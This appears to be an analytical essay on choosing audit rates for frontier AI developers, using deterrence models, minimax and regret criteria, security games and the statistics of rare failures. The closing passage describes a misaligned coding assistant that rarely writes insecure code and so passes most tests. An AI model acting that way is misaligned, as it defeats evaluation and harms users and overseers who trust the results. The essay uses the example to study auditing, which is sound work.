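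Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that no one could sue over human extinction, or over a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller harms that tend to accompany uninsurable risks, so that developers would pay while courts still function. Courts and juries would have to estimate how closely the smaller harms and the larger risks are connected, which would be difficult. A penalty that follows an audit has the advantage of coming before the disaster.

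Most of Shavell's remedies put something other than the injurer's own assets at risk. One extends liability to a parent company. Another is criminal punishment, which is costly for society but works as a threat regardless of what a company owns. Compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer can't observe how careful its client is, because a fully insured developer has less reason to be careful than one that could lose its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that minimum asset requirements can also keep out parties that should be allowed to operate. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000, whose owner could pay for that risk but doesn't have $2 million in assets. This is less of a worry for frontier AI, because a company without large resources could hardly train the models.

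### The developer's own stake in avoiding disaster

The basic model assumes that the developer loses nothing in a disaster. If it instead expects to lose s from an uncaught violation, violating is worth b − qdF − (1 − qd)s. The developer pays the penalty if an audit catches it and bears the expected loss s if none does. Setting this to zero gives the new deterrence threshold:

q = (b − s)/(d(F − s))

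If a developer would lose all of the 500 it owns in a disaster, and an uncaught violation leads to disaster 1 time in 100, then s is 500 × 0.01 = 5. The threshold falls from 0.25 to 5/(0.8 × 45) = 0.14. At s = 8 the threshold is 0.06, and at s = 10 the developer complies without any audits.

The possible loss to society, L, can now affect the threshold, but only if L grows because a disaster becomes more likely. If the probability of disaster doubles to 1 in 50, the developer's stake doubles to 10 and it needs no auditing. If the damage doubles instead, society loses twice as much, but the developer still loses only the 500 it owns, so the threshold stays at 0.14. The stake also depends on the developer's own estimate of the probability. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 has a stake of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.24, almost as high as with no stake.

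A stake of this size raises the feasibility limit only slightly. When an audit is certain, the developer risks disaster only if the audit misses the violation, so the largest gain that audits can deter is dF + (1 − d)s. With s = 5, this limit is 41, compared with 40 without the stake.

If the stake is larger than the penalty, more auditing can cause violations. Suppose the penalty is 1, the gain is 10 and the stake is 12. Without audits, violating is worth −2, so the developer complies. If an audit is certain, violating is worth 10 − 0.8 − 2.4 = 6.8, because four times in five the auditor stops the violation before it can ruin the developer, which then pays the small penalty and keeps its gain. The developer switches from complying to violating once the audit rate passes 0.23. A stake larger than the penalty is plausible in practice, since a developer with $20 billion to lose has a stake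 above $1 million whenever a violation has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of ruining it. A larger penalty would remove the problem, as would making a caught developer forfeit its gain.

Friedman, like Weil, wants developers to share liability for a catastrophe that one of them can't pay for, with riskier developers paying more. Suppose six developers own 500 each. The one that violates still expects to lose only 5, so sharing liability doesn't directly deter it. But the other five now also expect to lose 5 each, or 25 together, which is more than the 10 the violator gains. They would have good reason to monitor the violator, or even to pay for the safety measure themselves. None of them would find it worth paying the whole 10 alone, so they would have to organise. Friedman suggests agreements between companies on safety practices and third-party audits, with an exemption from antitrust law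 if necessary.

### How competition raises the gain

A developer in a race gains more from skipping a safety measure than the expense it avoids, because skipping the measure also improves its chance of finishing first. Suppose skipping the measure saves 10 and raises the chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points. If the prize is worth 100, the total gain is 20 and the deterrence threshold is 0.50. If the prize is worth more than 300, the gain exceeds 40 and no audit rate can deter the violation.

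The first company to release a highly capable model could win very large prizes. Friedman lists market share, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical power as possible rewards. He also quotes Elon Musk, who said he had held back on humanoid robots and AI until he realised the technology was coming with or without him. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews models in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In one, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves those resources towards speed.

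Experiments with simplified races suggest that the gain also depends on whether a company is ahead or behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development each round. A safe choice advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always has the higher payoff within a round, but it builds up a private risk that the company will lose everything, including the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They may have had more to gain by catching up, or less to lose. Either would raise the audit rate needed to deter a company that is behind.

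Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, which makes deterrence harder. Suppose that violating earns a developer 30 if its rival complies and 50 if its rival violates, because falling behind is so damaging. If the regulator always audits and dF is 40, both developers comply when each expects the other to comply. When each expects the other to violate, both violate, and no audit rate can deter them. A penalty of 62.5 would be enough to make complying the better choice in both cases. The regulator should therefore compare the limit with the gain from violating when rivals also violate.

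### Nuclear smuggling, where the attacker gains what the defender loses

The limit is hardest to meet when the party being inspected wants the disaster to happen. In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) study whether the US could deter terrorists from shipping in a nuclear bomb by inspecting only some containers, rather than all of them as some people had demanded.

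The defender moves first, choosing how many containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation. The attacker then decides whether to try to smuggle in a bomb. Acquiring and smuggling the bomb costs the attacker an amount a. If the bomb gets through, the attacker gains V, which equals the damage to the defender, and loses k1 to retaliation. If an inspection foils the attempt, the attacker loses k0 to retaliation. An inspection of the right container finds the bomb with probability p, which is the detection power.

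If the defender inspects a random share q of the containers, it catches a single bomb with probability qp. The attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − qp)(V − k1) − qp × k0 − a

Setting this to zero gives the share that the defender has to inspect:

q = (1/p)(1 − (a + k0)/(V − k1 + k0))

*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) lists the original study's estimates of $3 trillion for the damage V and $500 million to $1 billion for the attacker's cost a. The next table uses $1 billion for a.

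| Retaliation | Share needed, p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 111% | 125% |
| $2.98 trillion after a successful attack | 95% | 106% | 119% |
| The same, plus $50 billion after a foiled attempt | 27% | 30% | 34% |

A share above 100% means that even inspecting every container wouldn't deter the attacker. Without retaliation, a perfect inspection system would have to open all but 4,000 of the estimated 12 million containers to deter the attacker, because it would risk its $1 billion for a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing $3 trillion in damage. If p is 0.8, deterrence fails, but inspecting everything is still worthwhile against an attacker that is sure to try. At $30 per container, it costs $360 million and cuts the expected damage by $2.4 trillion, to $600 billion.

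The threat of $50 billion in retaliation after a foiled attempt has such a large effect because the threat of $2.98 trillion after a successful attack leaves the attacker a gain of only $20 billion. Without the larger threat, the smaller one would reduce the required share only to 98.3%. The 27% figure is too sensitive to the assumed damage to serve as a recommended inspection rate. If the damage were $4 trillion and nothing else changed, the defender would have to inspect 95% of containers. Still, without severe retaliation, inspecting a fraction of the containers probably won't deter the attacker. Haphuriwat and colleagues find that this general conclusion holds when they vary the parameters, and it seems sound.

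Real inspections were also much weaker than the model requires. Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, describe a system that tested only the 2–3% of containers that software marked as suspicious. They assumed that the software would flag a container holding a bomb at most 5% of the time. A high probability of detecting a plutonium weapon would have cost several billion dollars a year, and there was still no practical way to reliably detect moderately shielded uranium. *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (2011) points out that the same screening system also has to deal with several kinds of smuggler, including those bringing in dirty bombs or assault rifles. Inspecting enough containers to deter gun smugglers might do nothing to deter a nuclear attacker.

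Shan and Zhuang add a third stage, in which the defender decides after the attempt whether to retaliate. It retaliates only if the cost of doing so is less than the reputation it would lose by backing down plus the public approval it would gain by following through. If the threat to retaliate after a successful attack is not credible, the attacker ignores it, and Shan and Zhuang find that the defender may have to inspect every container. The defender's costs of retaliating affect how many containers it has to inspect only by affecting whether the attacker believes the threat.

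### How far a developer resembles a smuggler

The same formula gives the minimum audit rate that deters the developer and the smuggler. It is the violator's payoff from an uncaught violation, divided by the product of the detection power and the amount the violator loses by being caught. The penalty F corresponds to retaliation after a foiled attempt, and the developer's stake s corresponds to retaliation after a successful one.

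A profit-seeking developer has very different motives from the smuggler, who is in the zero-sum contest described earlier. The developer's gain may be the same whether the worst case is a power cut or a pandemic. The developer also has assets to lose and a product that a regulator can keep off the market. A penalty of a few times its gain can be enough to deter it, but a threat against the smuggler has to be on the scale of the damage. Someone who steals a model to carry out an attack is much closer to the smuggler, and fines are unlikely to have any effect.

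A regulator's threats against a large developer may still have the weakness that Shan and Zhuang describe. Friedman, who wants developers to bear more of the risk, suggests that keeping a developer in business after a catastrophe may be better if it is close to a major safety breakthrough, or if less scrupulous rivals would acquire its staff and technology. A government that depends on the developer's models would have another reason for leniency. If developers expect a nominal penalty of 50 to end in a settlement of 10, dF is 8 and no audit rate will deter them. A penalty of 15 that they are sure to pay in full if caught deters them at an audit rate of 0.83.

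## What do minimax and minimax regret recommend?

If the regulator knows only that the developer's gain from violating lies between 5 and 20, minimax and minimax regret both recommend an announced audit rate of 0.50, however large L is. If the regulator instead assumes that audits can't influence the developer's behaviour, both criteria recommend auditing almost everyone. That assumption is usually a mistake, though it makes the calculation easier.

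Both criteria are meant for a decision-maker who can list the possibilities, called states, but can't credibly say how likely each one is. *Minimax loss* picks the action whose largest loss in any state is smallest. Economists often state the same rule in terms of gains and call it maximin. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) traces minimax loss to Abraham Wald's work of 1950 and minimax regret to a 1951 article by Leonard Savage.

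*Minimax regret* first subtracts the loss that nothing could have avoided. The regret of an action in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available action would have had in that state. The rule picks the action whose greatest regret is smallest. If ℓ(q, s) is the loss from audit rate q in state s, the two rules are

minimax loss: choose q to minimise max over s of ℓ(q, s)

minimax regret: choose q to minimise max over s of [ℓ(q, s) − min over r of ℓ(r, s)]

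where r runs over all the audit rates the regulator could have chosen. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes the minimax-regret choice as the one that is uniformly nearest to optimal.

### Compliance and violation as unknown states

Suppose there are two states, compliance and violation. The regulator's expected loss is q if the developer complies and 1,000 − 799q if it violates. Violation is worse at every audit rate, so minimizing the maximum loss means minimizing the loss from a violation, which is smallest when q is 1. In general, the loss from a violation is L − q(dL − c), so minimax loss recommends auditing everyone whenever dL exceeds c, or whenever L exceeds 1.25 in the running example.

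If the developer complies, the best action in hindsight is not to audit, so the regret is cq. If it violates, the best action is to audit with certainty, which gives a loss of 201, so the regret is (1 − q)(dL − c).

| Audit rate | Regret if the developer complies | Regret if it violates | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 799 | 799 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 599.25 | 599.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 399.50 | 399.50 |
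| 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| 0.99875 | 0.99875 | 0.99875 | 0.99875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The greatest regret is smallest where the two regrets are equal:

cq = (1 − q)(dL − c), so q = 1 − c/(dL) = 0.99875

The chance of no audit is then 1 in 800. This equals the equilibrium violation rate because both come from weighing the loss of 1 from an unnecessary audit against the loss of 799 from skipping a necessary one.

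Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general formula for dividing a population between two treatments. The share that gets treatment B is the greatest regret from giving everyone A, divided by the sum of the greatest regrets from giving everyone A and giving everyone B. With auditing as treatment B and an L of 1,000, this share is 799/800. Manski defends dividing the population as a way to diversify, but when the loss is catastrophic, almost everyone gets the same treatment anyway. At an L of 2, minimax regret recommends auditing 37.5% of the time and minimax loss recommends auditing every time. The difference shrinks to one audit in 800 at an L of 1,000, and to one in 800,000 at an L of 1,000,000.

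If the regulator must choose between always auditing and never auditing, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that the developer violates with probability 0.5. Both favor auditing if dL is more than 2c. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has a similar result for policy choice, where minimax regret agrees with a planner who expects the midpoint of the possible range. But a 50% chance of violation is a strange assumption about a developer that knows it will be audited.

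### Where this calculation goes wrong

Full auditing has a worst-case loss of 201, but that loss occurs only if the developer violates knowing that it will be audited, even though it would do better by complying. The calculation ignores the developer's response to the audit rate, which Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. It also gives a maximum regret of 599.25 at an audit rate of 0.25, although a developer with a gain of 10 complies at that rate.

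Minimising regret while holding the other side's moves fixed can also lead to too little inspection. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2011) describes a police chief who chooses between high and low inspection on roads used by tourists. Low inspection gives the chief a payoff of 0.2 if drivers speed and 1 if they don't. High inspection gives 0.19 and 0.7. Low inspection is better in both cases, so any method that minimises regret while holding the drivers' moves fixed will choose it. The drivers then speed, and the chief gets 0.2. If the chief instead commits to high inspection a fifth of the time, speeding is no better for drivers than obeying the limit, so they obey it and the chief gets 0.94.

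Blocki and colleagues propose a measure of regret that accounts for how the opponent reacts within a limited window, such as a tourist's week-long stay. The police chief can use it without knowing what drivers gain by speeding. In their example, the best fixed plan is heavy inspection every seventh day, because each new group of tourists sees it once and behaves for the rest of the week. A frontier developer will remember the regulator's record for longer than a week, so this remedy suits hospitals with temporary staff better than it suits AI.

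### Regret when the developer responds

A better list of states contains facts that the developer doesn't change in response to the audit rate, such as how much it would gain by violating. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) takes this approach. Its regulator doesn't know the monopolist's costs or the demand for its product, but accounts for how the firm will respond to each policy. Regret is the difference between what a fully informed regulator could have achieved and what this regulator achieves.

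Suppose the AI regulator commits to an audit rate q, knowing only that the developer's gain from a violation, b, lies between 5 and 20. The lowest rate that deters a violation is b/40, which could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.50. A regulator that knew b would audit at that rate and lose b/40. Regret is the additional loss from choosing a different rate. If q is higher than b/40, the regret is the unnecessary auditing, q − b/40. If q is too low, the developer violates, and the regret is 1,000 − 799q − b/40.

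At an audit rate of 0.49, the worst case is a developer with a gain just above 19.6, and the regret is about 608. At 0.50, no developer in the range violates. The greatest regret is then for a developer with a gain of 5, which a rate of 0.125 would have deterred, so it is 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375. Higher rates only add waste, and the greatest regret at a rate of 1 is 0.875. Minimax regret and minimax loss therefore both recommend a rate of 0.50, where the worst-case loss is 0.50, compared with 201 in the earlier calculation.

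This answer hardly depends on L. A rate just below 0.50 has a maximum regret of about 0.6L, so 0.50 is better for any L above 0.625. For an extreme L, the answer depends on the upper bound on the developer's gain.

| Largest possible gain | Rate under both criteria | Greatest regret | Worst-case loss, L = 1,000 | Worst-case loss, L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
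| 20 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.875 | 201 | 200,001 |

Once the bound passes dF = 40, the worst case is a developer that no audit rate can deter. Auditing everyone is still optimal under both criteria, but the worst-case loss jumps from 1 to 201 or 200,001 while the greatest regret stays the same. Regret only compares audit rates with each other, and against this developer no rate would have done better than auditing everyone. The greatest regret can therefore be low, because the regulator has chosen its audit rate well, even when no one is safe.

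### A planner who has seen only one audit rate

A regulator may have some experience but no credible bound on the gain. *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (Manski, 2005) studies a planner, such as a police authority, who decides what share of people to search. The planner has observed the offence rate at only one search rate. The planner knows that more searching never raises offending, but not how much it lowers it, if at all.

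Let q₀ be the past audit rate and v₀ the violation rate observed at that rate. The violation rate could be anything from v₀ to 1 if the audit rate were lower, and anything from zero to v₀ if it were higher. Manski assumes that a search always finds the offence, so d is 1. His planner also counts the cost of punishing offenders. Suppose that this cost is zero, q₀ is 0.25, v₀ is 1%, L is 1,000 and c is 1.

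The planner first discards any rate that is certain to do worse than some other rate. If v₀L is greater than c, this rules out every rate below q₀. Each audit prevents v₀L of harm on average, so raising such a rate prevents harm worth more than the extra audits cost, even if nobody is deterred. Here v₀L is 10, so the planner discards every rate below 0.25. If L were 50, v₀L would be 0.5, and the planner would instead discard every rate above q₀ + v₀L(1 − q₀)/c = 0.625, because such a rate would cost more than it could save.

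To minimize the maximum loss, the planner assumes the highest violation rate that the evidence allows, which is 1 if the audit rate is below q₀ and v₀ otherwise. The best choice is then to audit no one, keep the old audit rate q₀, or audit everyone. When L is 1,000, the planner audits everyone, because each audit costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 10. When L is 50, the planner keeps the old rate of 0.25.

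Minimax regret balances two ways of being wrong. The planner may have stopped just short of a rate that would have ended all violations, and then regrets v₀L(1 − q). Or violations would already have ended at q₀, and the planner regrets c(q − q₀) in wasted audits. Setting these equal gives

q = (v₀L + cq₀)/(v₀L + c) = 10.25/11 = 0.93

When L is 1,000,000, the rate is 0.99993. L matters again because this planner, unlike one who knows that b is at most 20, can never be sure that violations have stopped.

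The observed violation rate, v₀, therefore matters a great deal. If v₀ is exactly zero, both criteria stay at 0.25 however large L is. If v₀ is 1 in 100,000 and L is 1,000,000, minimax regret rises to 0.93 and minimax loss to 1. A regulator with 20 developers cannot use its own records to tell these two cases apart.

Manski then compares searches made before the harm with searches made after it. An early search prevents the harm and deters others, while a late one only deters. For late searches, minimax never recommends a search rate above the old one, because in the worst case additional searches add cost without deterring anyone. In the example, the recommended rate drops from 1 for early searches to 0.25 for late ones.

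Manski's 2005 draft says that for late searches, minimax regret can't choose between the rates from 0.25 to 1, because they all have a greatest regret of v₀L = 10. This is right for every rate below 1, since a slightly higher rate might have ended the violations. But no rate is higher than 1, so the greatest regret there is only the cost of an audit, and minimax regret favours auditing everyone. Minimax recommends a rate of 0.25 on the same evidence. An annual audit of models that have been in public use for months is partly a late search, so a regulator of AI developers could well find that the two criteria disagree.

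### Security games with uncertain payoffs

When a developer can break the rules in several ways, the regulator needs to know which violation tempts the developer most. In the earlier example with three safety measures and one audit, underestimating by 1 the gain from skipping measure C raised the expected harm from about 667 to about 667,000. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, provide a way to guard against such errors when the defender of several targets knows only a range for the attacker's payoff at each one.

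Their method first finds the payoff the attacker can guarantee by choosing its best target under the most pessimistic values. The attacker might choose any target whose highest possible payoff reaches that level. The defender then chooses the coverage that gives the best worst-case result across those targets.

In the three-measure example, where skipping C is by far the most dangerous violation, suppose that the gain from skipping C is between 19 and 21, while the gains for A and B are known to be 10 and 20. The robust audit rates are about 0.16 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.43 for C. If B's rate is then reduced very slightly, the developer skips B wherever C's gain falls in that range, and the expected harm is about 673. This protects against a loss of 667,000 and adds less than 7 to the expected harm.

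Kiekintveld and colleagues find a similar pattern in randomly generated games. The robust strategy does slightly worse than the standard one if the defender's original estimates were right, but guarantees much more if they were wrong. Their algorithm also computes it quickly, solving games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for games with 300.

Still, a defender who looks only at the worst loss can waste resources on a target where they can make little difference. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets and one guard, where the attacker's payoffs at each target could lie anywhere in the same wide range.

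| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Guarding under maximin | Guarding under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

Maximin always puts the guard on target 1, where an unguarded attack does the most damage, although guarding it improves the result only from −7 to −6. If the attacker then chooses target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11. Minimax regret spreads the guard over all three targets and cuts the greatest regret to 6.2. An AI regulator would make the maximin mistake if it spent its whole budget on the most frightening danger when its audits could hardly detect it.

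Regret is harder to compute, because the defender has to compare its strategy with the best alternative for every possible set of payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues start from a sample of payoffs and find the strategy with the least regret on that sample. They then search for the payoffs that give this strategy the most regret, add them to the sample and repeat. Games with 50 targets took about ten minutes to solve.

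They also use regret to decide what to investigate. Their program picks the target for which an expert's answer should reduce regret most, and the expert says whether the attacker's payoffs there are above or below the middle of the current range. With 20 targets, the best practical version reduced regret much faster than random questions did. In the single-developer example, the question would be whether the gain is above 12.5. If the answer is no, the audit rate falls from 0.50 to 0.3125; otherwise it stays at 0.50. Either answer halves the maximum regret to 0.1875, but only evidence that lowers the upper bound reduces auditing.

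### Sensitivity to the options and states on the list

Adding an option that nobody chooses can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the developer has already decided whether to comply, so its behaviour is a fixed state. The regulator can run an ordinary audit, have outsiders repeat all the safety tests at a cost of 150, or cancel the release. Cancelling costs society 400 in lost benefits if the model is safe, but 20 if it isn't.

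| Option | Loss if the developer complied | Loss if it violated |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 1 | 201 |
| Repeat all tests | 150 | 150 |
| Cancel the release | 400 | 20 |

If cancelling is not allowed, the greatest regret is 51 for the audit and 149 for repeating the tests, so the regulator audits. If cancelling is allowed, the best possible loss after a violation falls from 150 to 20, which raises the audit's greatest regret to 181. Repeating the tests still has a greatest regret of 149, and cancelling has one of 399, so the regulator switches to repeating the tests, even though the only change was to add an option it rejects.

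*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) relies on a weaker consistency condition, which minimax regret satisfies. It requires that adding an option never change the choice between the old ones if the new option is not strictly the best in any state. A defender of regret can therefore answer that cancelling was never irrelevant, since it would have been the best response to a violation. This answer is fair in theory, but in practice it gives whoever drafts the list of options some power over the result. An agency could make its preferred policy look better by leaving out a rival's best idea.

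Minimax loss avoids this problem because it recommends repeating the tests in both cases. However, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024) note in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that it violates a different axiom, independence. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in a lottery.

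Minimax loss can also make evidence useless. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in a broad class of policy problems it keeps the status quo regardless of the data. According to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015), Savage raised this objection and offered minimax regret as the remedy. Parmigiani argued in 1992 that regret has the same flaw, but it avoids the flaw in the learning problem of *Learning Against Nature*, so whether regret makes use of evidence seems to depend on the problem. If compliance and violation are treated as fixed states, a thousand clean audits change neither criterion's recommendation, because violation is still possible the next time. If the unknown is the developer's gain, evidence can change both recommendations, since good evidence about the developer's finances narrows the range of possible gains.

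The recommendation also depends on where the list of states ends. Adding a gain of 30 to the list raises the audit rate to 0.75, even if the regulator thinks that gain has only a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Manski accepts that the list is subjective but says it should come from credible theory and data. He also concedes that decision theory deals only with "known unknowns", so a way of cheating that nobody has thought of can't affect the result.

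Davidovitch and Ben-Haim (2008), in *Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities*, do not have to choose where the list ends. Their decision-maker sets the largest acceptable loss and picks the action that stays within it under the widest range of errors in the estimates. They apply this to Israeli drivers who run red lights. By their best estimate, violations would be lowest if drivers under 31 received 26.8% of police resources; they actually received 14.5%. But that plan reaches its predicted minimum only if the estimate is exactly right. If a cut from 0.050 to 0.049 violations per driver is enough, a share of 20% can tolerate larger errors.

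An AI regulator could use the same method. If it is willing to lose 0.60 per developer, it should audit at a rate of 0.60, which keeps the loss within that limit for any gain up to 24. If it is willing to lose 1, it can cover gains up to 40. For larger gains, audits alone can't keep the loss below 201. The regulator doesn't have to specify how large the gain could be, but it does have to decide how much protection is worth paying for, because the method doesn't determine that.

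### When the loss has no upper bound

Minimax loss can't rank audit rates if L could be arbitrarily large and some violations will happen regardless. An audit misses one violation in five, so even full auditing has an unlimited worst-case loss, as does every lower rate. Minimax regret still recommends full auditing, since any lower rate has unlimited regret. If the regulator knows that the gain is at most 20, both criteria still recommend a rate of 0.50, because the developer complies at that rate and L is never incurred.

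Minimizing expected loss has a related problem. If L is infinite, a policy that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of disaster has the same infinite expected loss as one that leaves a 1 in a billion chance. If L is finite but has no upper limit, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs any fixed cost once L is large enough. For example, a measure that costs 1,000 and reduces the chance of disaster by one in a trillion is worth buying once L is above 10¹⁵.

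Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, and the errors can go in either direction. Suppose each audit has a one in a million chance of leaking the developer's model, which would cause the same loss L. When L is 1,000, this adds 0.001 to the cost of an audit and hardly matters. As L grows, the ordinary cost of 1 becomes irrelevant. Auditing a developer whose behaviour is already settled is then worthwhile only if the developer violates with a probability above 1.25 in a million, so the decision depends entirely on how two guesses about tiny probabilities compare.

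One option is to cap L, on the ground that humanity can lose only a finite amount. The cap would be enormous and people would disagree about it, and two disasters near it would count as almost equally bad even if one were much worse. Another option is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But 10,000 separate decisions that each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million add up to a risk of almost 1%, and this rule would ignore all of them. For audit rates, relying on deterrence is probably better wherever the gain has a credible bound, because the calculation then doesn't need a value for L.

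### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian regulator assigns a probability to every state and minimises the average loss. Minimising the average regret would lead to the same choice, because the lowest possible loss in each state is the same whatever the regulator does. The regulator's choice doesn't depend on rejected options, and it gives unlikely states little weight.

If the regulator thinks that every gain from 5 to 20 is equally likely, it also chooses a rate of 0.50. It chooses a lower rate only if it is confident that high gains are rare, and, as with the safety margin discussed earlier, the confidence it needs grows with L. If the gain is either 10 or 20, a Bayesian regulator stays at 0.25 only if it puts the chance of a gain of 20 below 1 in 3,200. When L is 1,000,000, it must put that chance below 1 in 3.2 million. Few people know a company's finances that well, so when L is catastrophic,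 a Bayesian regulator that doesn't overstate its confidence tends to move towards the worst-case rate.

The Bayesian can also be the more cautious of the two. Someone who sets the upper bound at 20 ignores the possibility of a gain of 25. A Bayesian who uses the earlier exponential distribution, which has no upper bound, audits more than half the time when L is 1,000 and even more often as L grows.

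Defenders of worst-case reasoning reply that the probabilities are often invented. Manski says that the Bayesian approach has no special appeal unless the planner can justify the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues add that in counter-terrorism, probabilities can be nearly as hard to assess as payoffs. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* answers the complaint that minimax assumes a hostile world by arguing that the assumption expresses an attitude to risk, not a belief about reality. That attitude is reasonable for a regulator that could never recover from a mistake, but it doesn't justify including states in which developers break the rules against their own interests.

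The regulator could also use data to estimate the distribution of gains. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse a firm that sets one audit rate for many agents, using an estimate of how they differ in what they would lose if caught. The firm's regret is at most twice the value of deterring one agent, multiplied by the largest error in the estimated distribution. If deterring one developer is worth about 1,000, an error of one percentage point guarantees only that regret is at most 20. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require an error of less than 0.05 percentage points. By a standard statistical bound, that would take about 7 million observations, and there are perhaps 20 frontier developers.

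## How much can a random sample show about a rare failure?

A modest random sample can catch a developer that repeatedly breaks the rules. Showing that a failure is rare takes thousands of checks that find no failures, and catching every failure requires auditing almost everything with almost no errors.

### Catching a repeat offender and never missing once

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a company with 20 controls, or internal safeguards. Each year an auditor examines 8 of them with a detection power of 0.8. If one control is defective, the auditor picks it with probability 0.4 and then notices the defect with probability 0.8, so the chance of catching it in one audit is 0.32. If the company never repairs it, the chance of catching it at least once in t audits is

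1 − (1 − 0.32)^t

The chance of detecting the defect at least once is 0.686 after three audits and 0.98 after ten. These figures assume that each audit has the same, independent chance of detecting it. If the auditor's methods cannot detect a fifth of all defects, the average chance drops to 0.63 after three audits and never rises above 0.8.

Suppose the company commits a different violation each year, and any of them could cause a disaster before the next audit. Over three years, the auditor still has a 0.686 chance of catching at least one. The chance of catching all three is 0.32³, or about 3%, so the auditor misses at least one 97% of the time. Even if the auditor examined all 20 controls every year, they would miss at least one violation 49% of the time.

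The same audits could still prevent the violations, because a 0.32 chance of being caught is above the 0.2 needed for deterrence in the running example. Sampling can therefore deter violations even when it would miss most of them. Deterrence can't prevent accidental failures, so audits help with those only by detecting them.

The next table shows the chance that the audits miss at least one accidental failure, if such failures occur at a rate ε of 0.00125 per developer per year. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year, so 20 developers operating for a decade add up to 200 developer-years.

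| Developer-years | No audits | Audit rate 0.25 | Audit rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 22% | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 63% | 22% |

If 1 escaped failure in 100 leads to a disaster, the chance of a disaster in 200 developer-years is about 0.2% at an audit rate of 0.25. But to keep the chance of any escape over that time below 1%, audits would have to catch 96% of failures, and no audit rate can achieve that when detection power is 0.8.

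### What a run of clean audits proves

Suppose that each check has the same chance p of meeting a failure, that the checks are independent, and that a check always reveals a failure that is there. The chance that n checks in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

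The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

One clean audit at each of 20 developers gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, so the record is compatible with a failure at one developer in seven. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.125% takes about 2,400 clean checks, or about 3,000 if each check catches only 80% of failures. If one check finds a failure, the number needed rises from 2,400 to about 3,800.

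A regulator that audits 20 developers once a year would need 120 years to collect 2,400 audits, or 480 years at an audit rate of 0.25. If L is 1,000,000, the equilibrium violation rate is one in 800,000, and confirming it would take 2.4 million clean audits. The rate would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unrealistic when developers release a new model every few months.

The probability that a developer or a model is safe also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand and on how often an unsafe one would fail, so the upper bound alone doesn't give it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. The example assumes a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code, and that a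 misaligned model does so 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that it is misaligned drops below 1 in 20,000. That result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. A misaligned model that writes insecure code 0.1% of the time would pass all the tests 37% of the time, so the auditor should still put the chance of misalignment at 27%. Such a model would write about ten pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses.

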